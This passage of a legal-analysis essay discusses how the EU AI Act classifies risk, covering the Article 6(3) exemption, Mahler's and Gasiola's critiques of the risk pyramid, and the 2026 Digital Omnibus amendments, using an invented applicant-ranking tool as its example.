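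Article 3(2) supplies the definition of risk that the Proposal lacked. It defines risk as the usual combination of probability and severity, which gives some support to those who see the Act as risk management. But it sets no scale for either factor and no threshold at which a risk becomes high, and it doesn't show how the lawmakers chose the uses in Annex III. Ebers doubts that such a definition suits fundamental rights, since an act either violates a right or doesn't, and averaging across society can hide the violation of one person's rights. A provider still begins by comparing its system's intended purpose with the lists, and the definition becomes useful only at the next step.

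### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under the Proposal, every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Parliament and the Council both wanted a second condition, that the system was also likely to pose a significant risk. In the adopted version, a listed system is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider decides whether this exception applies, so a concrete risk assessment can now change a system's class.

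Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of something a person has already done, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It also exempts a system that looks for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, provided that the system is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to the authorities on request. The exemption is not available for AI in products such as medical devices, which become high-risk by the other route.

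A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will perform at work.

The applicant-ranking tool does that, so it stays high-risk. It would probably have stayed high-risk anyway, because a ranking influences whom the employer invites to an interview. Even if the provider had excellent evidence that the hypothetical improvement left the tool doing very little harm, the tool would still be high-risk under the law.

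A tool that only reformats applications has a much better case for the exemption. For example, it might copy each applicant's education and work history from CVs in different layouts into a standard form, which a recruiter then reads. Because the tool is used in recruitment, its provider has reason to treat it as a listed use. But Recital 53 includes converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the tool does not score, sort or leave out applicants, the provider can probably claim the exemption. It then has to document and register the tool instead of meeting all the high-risk requirements.

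This depends on the tool's role being as limited as it sounds. If it regularly dropped foreign qualifications from the form, it could influence who gets the job, and an authority might reject the provider's assessment. The provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a ranking system into harmless-looking parts. Airia's *The Article 6(3) Filter* (2026), a software vendor's guide, advises companies that for chains of AI agents the test applies to the whole system, not to each component.

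The exemption makes the Act more risk-based than the Proposal, because the risk of an individual system can now affect its classification. However, a provider can use a concrete assessment only to take a harmless system out of the high-risk class. No assessment can move a dangerous system into that class if its use is not listed, which Gasiola calls a significant loophole. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but this takes time and affects a whole class of systems.

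The lawmakers provided a case-by-case correction for harmless systems wrongly classed as high-risk, but not for dangerous systems they had missed. If the levels were mainly for managing risk, one would expect the lawmakers to have worried at least as much about the missed systems. The error they did correct is the one that makes a law disproportionate. Legal certainty may explain part of this, since companies would object if an authority could declare an unlisted product high-risk after its release. Even so, the exemption fits Mahler's reading better than anything in the proposal he analysed.

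## Mahler's revised analysis and the law in 2025–2026

Mahler reached the same conclusion about the adopted Act in *Risk Narrative*, a 2025 book chapter he had first presented at a conference in Trier in 2024. He wrote that sorting AI systems into risk levels is "not primarily geared toward" reducing risk and serves to keep the law proportionate. He added that most of the levels appear only in a story lawmakers tell about the Act, which gives the chapter its title.

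### Risk regulation and risk-based regulation

Mahler's argument now starts by distinguishing two terms from regulatory theory, risk regulation and risk-based regulation. Risk regulation is any intervention that aims to control a risk. In risk-based regulation, the content and strictness of the rules are designed to vary with how risky the regulated activity seems. A duty on every AI provider to test for discrimination would be risk regulation but not risk-based, because it would be the same for a spam filter and a tool that ranks job applicants. Older literature used "risk-based" more narrowly, to describe agencies that direct their inspectors to the worst problems, a practice Mahler would call risk-based enforcement.

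In these terms, the AI Act as a whole is risk regulation, since Article 1 names protection against the harmful effects of AI among its aims. Its risk levels are risk-based regulation. Mahler can therefore accept that the EU wanted to reduce risk and still hold that the levels serve a different purpose. This improves on his 2022 sentence about "aim and utility" because the claim depends less on what the Commission cared about most. It also removes most of the paradox, since "risk-based" now means fitting rules to risks. Mahler speaks of an irony instead, and his remaining complaint is that the label leads readers to expect risk management.

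To show that the label is optional, Mahler applies it to road traffic. Lawmakers could say that heavy military tanks pose an unacceptable risk and ban civilians from using them. Cars would be high-risk, with registration and safety checks. Electric scooters would be limited-risk, with a few requirements such as parking rules, and bicycles would be minimal-risk. These labels fit quite well but change nothing, because traffic law already treats the vehicles differently. Similarly, the speed limit drops when a driver leaves a motorway, but nobody describes this as moving from a high-risk zone to a medium-risk one. In Mahler's view, the different treatment follows largely from the need for proportionality, and describing it in terms of risk is optional but may help people understand it.

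The analogy is less helpful for judging whether the classes are right. Road authorities have long accident records and can check whether scooters should have lighter rules than cars. The EU had no comparable records for software that screens job applicants, so the argument there relies more on the label "high-risk" than it would for cars.

The word "risk" occurs 776 times in the Act and its annexes, by Mahler's count. Apart from its role in the risk levels, the concept connects product safety law with fundamental rights law. Product safety law deals with harms such as explosions and mechanical failures, and an engineer can use failure rates to estimate how often a surgical robot will injure a patient. In fundamental rights law, which deals with dignity, privacy and discrimination, lawyers weigh arguments and rarely compute a probability. By making providers manage risks to fundamental rights,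 the EU fitted both kinds of harm into the framework of product safety. It could have written binding principles instead, as the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, did in its 2024 convention on AI.

### How much of the pyramid is in the Act

Mahler finds only two explicit risk distinctions in the Act, between AI systems that are high-risk and those that are not, and between general-purpose AI models that present systemic risk and those that do not. Article 5 bans practices without describing their risk as unacceptable. Article 50, which now contains the transparency duties, does not classify the systems it covers as "limited risk", and "minimal risk" is not a legal term either. The pyramid omits "non-high-risk", the category that does matter in the text.

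The Proposal had no rules on general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different products. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter on these models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. A model presents systemic risk if its capabilities are so advanced that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act as adopted presumes such capabilities if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must identify and reduce the systemic risks. It must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it produce harmful or unintended output.

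This distinction has no place in the pyramid because the pyramid sorts AI systems by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose until someone builds a product with it. If one company uses a systemic-risk model for a spam filter and another uses the same model for the applicant-ranking tool, the model's provider has duties under Article 55 in both cases, but only the maker of the ranking tool has high-risk duties. Systemic risk is therefore neither above nor below high risk. Some versions of the pyramid show general-purpose models as a grey layer at the bottom, with arrows to the levels above, and Mahler thinks this disrupts the logic of the picture.

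Providers of the most capable models have to manage risk in the ordinary sense. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report, the EU's voluntary code of practice asks them to assign four kinds of responsibility within the company: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is sound. The threshold for systemic risk, however, works much like the high-risk list, because it exempts makers of weaker models from the heavier duties. Mahler counts the threshold as risk-based regulation, so his reading extends to a part of the law that did not exist when he wrote the first article.

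Mahler still finds the pyramid useful as a heuristic. It resembles a sideways version of the risk matrix that safety managers use, a coloured grid of probability against severity. He compares it to a "graphical user interface" for a law whose text is hard to read. The pyramid also makes the Act look systematic and modern, which helps lawmakers when the public is uneasy about a technology.

People could mistake the pyramid for the law itself. In October 2026 the European Commission still showed the pyramid on its *AI Act* web page, with the statement that the Act "defines 4 levels of risk". The European Parliament's research service was more careful in its timeline *AI Act* (2025), which it updated that month. It labels the levels of its pyramid "prohibited", "high-risk", "transparency risks" and "minimal-to-no risk", and explains in the summary that the Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose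 models by capability.

### Three judgements of one ranking tool

The Act does not provide a single assessment of risk, even for one AI system. Mahler shows this with a system to which three articles apply, and the invented applicant-ranking tool can serve as the example instead.

The provider first classifies the tool as high-risk under Article 6. In Mahler's version, the provider concludes that the system poses a "significant risk", but the ranking tool counts as high-risk without any such finding because it profiles people.

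The provider then carries out the risk management that Article 9 requires. Retraining lowers the rate of wrongful rejections from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, and the provider judges the residual risk acceptable. Mahler suggests that "acceptable" will in practice mean low or moderate. The provider may now sell the system, which is still classified as high-risk even though its remaining risk is low.

A year later, an employer uses the tool in a trade where many applicants have taken long career breaks, and the tool gives those applicants lower scores. The market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, can step in under Article 79 if the tool "presents a risk". The Act sets no threshold for this risk, and under Article 82 the authority can demand measures even if the tool complies with every requirement. A separate EU regulation on market surveillance uses the term "serious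 risk", which does not clearly correspond to any category in the Act.

Mahler calls the result a "risk-regulatory cacophony", but the three judgements are compatible. Article 6 concerns a class of products, Article 9 concerns one product after its provider has improved it, and Article 79 concerns what happens once people use it. Similarly, all cars need safety checks, a particular model can pass them, and the manufacturer may later recall it for faulty brakes. Much of the cacophony is a matter of vocabulary. The missing thresholds are more serious, because the provider and the authority can look at the same error rate and reach opposite conclusions, each with some support in the text.

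Mahler suggests that lawmakers could have given high-risk systems a neutral name, such as "regulated AI systems" or "Category A systems". The EU's Machinery Regulation lists especially hazardous machines in an annex without calling them high-risk, apparently to avoid stigmatising them. With a neutral name, a provider could say that its system has an acceptable residual risk without seeming to contradict itself. But the present name has the advantage that critics such as Edwards can demand evidence that the listed uses are risky. "Category A" would present the list as an administrative choice, which may be more accurate but is harder to challenge.

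### A decision diagram and a way to measure risk

Gasiola agrees that the pyramid misrepresents the Act, but he wants to rebuild the levels where Mahler treats most of them as a story. He replaces the pyramid with a diagram of yes-or-no questions. In simplified form, a provider answers them in this order:

1. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? If it does and no exception applies, the system is illegal.
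2. Does the system fall under EU product law as a product or safety component, and does the product need an outside check? If so, the system is high-risk.
3. Does Annex III list the intended use? If not, the system has minimal risk.
4. Does the system pose a significant risk? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it is "non-high-risk", and the provider must document and register it.

The diagram classifies the tool that only reformats CVs as non-high-risk at the last question. The tool fits no level of the pyramid, because it is neither high-risk nor free of duties. Mahler uses "non-high-risk" more broadly, for every system outside the high-risk class, including the spam filter. Gasiola drops the limited-risk level because transparency duties can apply to any system. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants may be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is a machine. He also leaves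 out general-purpose models, since their rules apply in parallel.

Gasiola is less convincing on exceptions to the prohibitions. Some exceptions only mark where a ban ends. For example, the Act bans predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality, so a provider whose software works differently goes on to check whether it is high-risk. Other exceptions allow a practice despite its dangers, such as emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola would automatically classify these systems as high-risk, because a system with excessive risks could otherwise face no mandatory requirements. That is sensible policy, but a provider could reasonably object to the resulting duties, because he bases them only on the need for a coherent scheme and not on the wording of Article 6.

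The diagram also contains no method for answering the last question. Gasiola leaves out the Article 6(3) criteria because they are not exhaustive and would complicate the diagram. In their August 2026 paper, Gasiola and colleagues examined what a provider or the Commission would have to measure.

The probability of harm depends on whether it is calculated for one applicant or for all applicants in a year. If a system wrongly rejects an average of 1 in 5,000 applicants, the probability of harm to any one applicant is 0.02%. In a year with 5,000 applicants, the probability of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or about 63%. Both figures are correct, so a provider that wants a low probability can report the first.

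The risk estimate also depends on how the assessor treats missing evidence. Suppose the tool still wrongly rejects 1 suitable applicant in 50, and the provider tests it on only 100 of them. The test has a 13% chance of finding no errors, in which case someone who estimates probability purely from observed frequencies could report a risk of zero. A cautious assessor would report the highest error rate compatible with the data, about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation of probability suits them, and they note that a provider can benefit from collecting less data under the frequency method. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

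Severity is harder to assess because a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and people value the same loss differently. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on such a loss, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But there is no such figure for harm to democracy or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking harms on a coarse scale, such as low to very high, and using past court decisions as evidence of which interests outweigh others.

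When several harms are possible, the usual product of probability and severity becomes a sum:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for each possible harmful event, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. Gasiola and colleagues think this sum alone cannot explain the Act, so they make it part of a wider balancing analysis. They first weigh the expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose. They then weigh how much regulation would reduce the risk against what it would cost companies and authorities. The right class is the lowest one that leaves an acceptable balance.

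This gives both risk and proportionality a role, but the two are difficult to combine. Multiplying a rating of "high" by 1 in 5,000 and subtracting a compliance cost requires first giving the rating a numerical value, which brings back the problem of valuing rights. Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political. Their framework could help the EU assess new uses, but it cannot supply the analysis that Mahler found missing behind the original lists.

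### The law in December 2026

The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on the high-risk class and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. In the draft, the Commission explains how it reads Article 6 and gives practical examples. It notes in the general principles that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

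Meanwhile the EU amended the Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The provider of the ranking tool therefore does not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet.

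| Change | Main reason the lawmakers gave |
|---|---|
| Later dates for the high-risk requirements | Late standards and national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected |
| Narrower definition of a "safety component" | The old definition could extend the high-risk class further than the risk-based approach justifies |
| Simpler registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Lower costs and better proportionality |
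| A duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, replacing a duty to ensure it | The strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones |
| Transfer of most rules for AI in machinery to machinery law | Overlap between the two laws |
| Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Severe harm to victims and the spread of "nudification" apps |

The reasons for the delay concern compliance. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the requirements. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. The privacy association IAPP reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. None of this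 is evidence that hiring tools are less dangerous than lawmakers had thought. The lawmakers said they did not want to reduce protection, yet job applicants must wait sixteen months longer for it. The delay can be defended on practical grounds, because requirements that companies do not know how to meet may protect few people.

The new definition of a safety component supports Mahler's analysis more directly than the delay does. Under Recital 7 of the Digital Omnibus, AI that merely improves a product's convenience or performance does not count as a safety component. The lawmakers used the "risk-based approach" as a reason to keep systems out of the high-risk class, which is the function Mahler attributed to it in 2022.

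The lawmakers justified the new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on different grounds. They cited sexual violence, lasting psychological harm and the wide use of the technology, but gave no estimate of probability. The bans also depend partly on how the individual system behaves. A provider may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards, so the law can treat two image generators with the same purpose differently. This is risk regulation in Mahler's sense, and the lawmakers introduced it by adding to Article 5, where they needed no risk level.

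All this is evidence of how the EU's institutions used the levels in 2026, under pressure from industry, but it reveals little about what the Commission intended in 2021. For machinery, the amendments also bring part of the law closer to Mahler's proposal on labels. According to the online commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, AI in machines now falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation. That regulation is due to include requirements corresponding to those for high-risk AI, so machine makers will find them in the law that Mahler recommended as a model for neutral labels.
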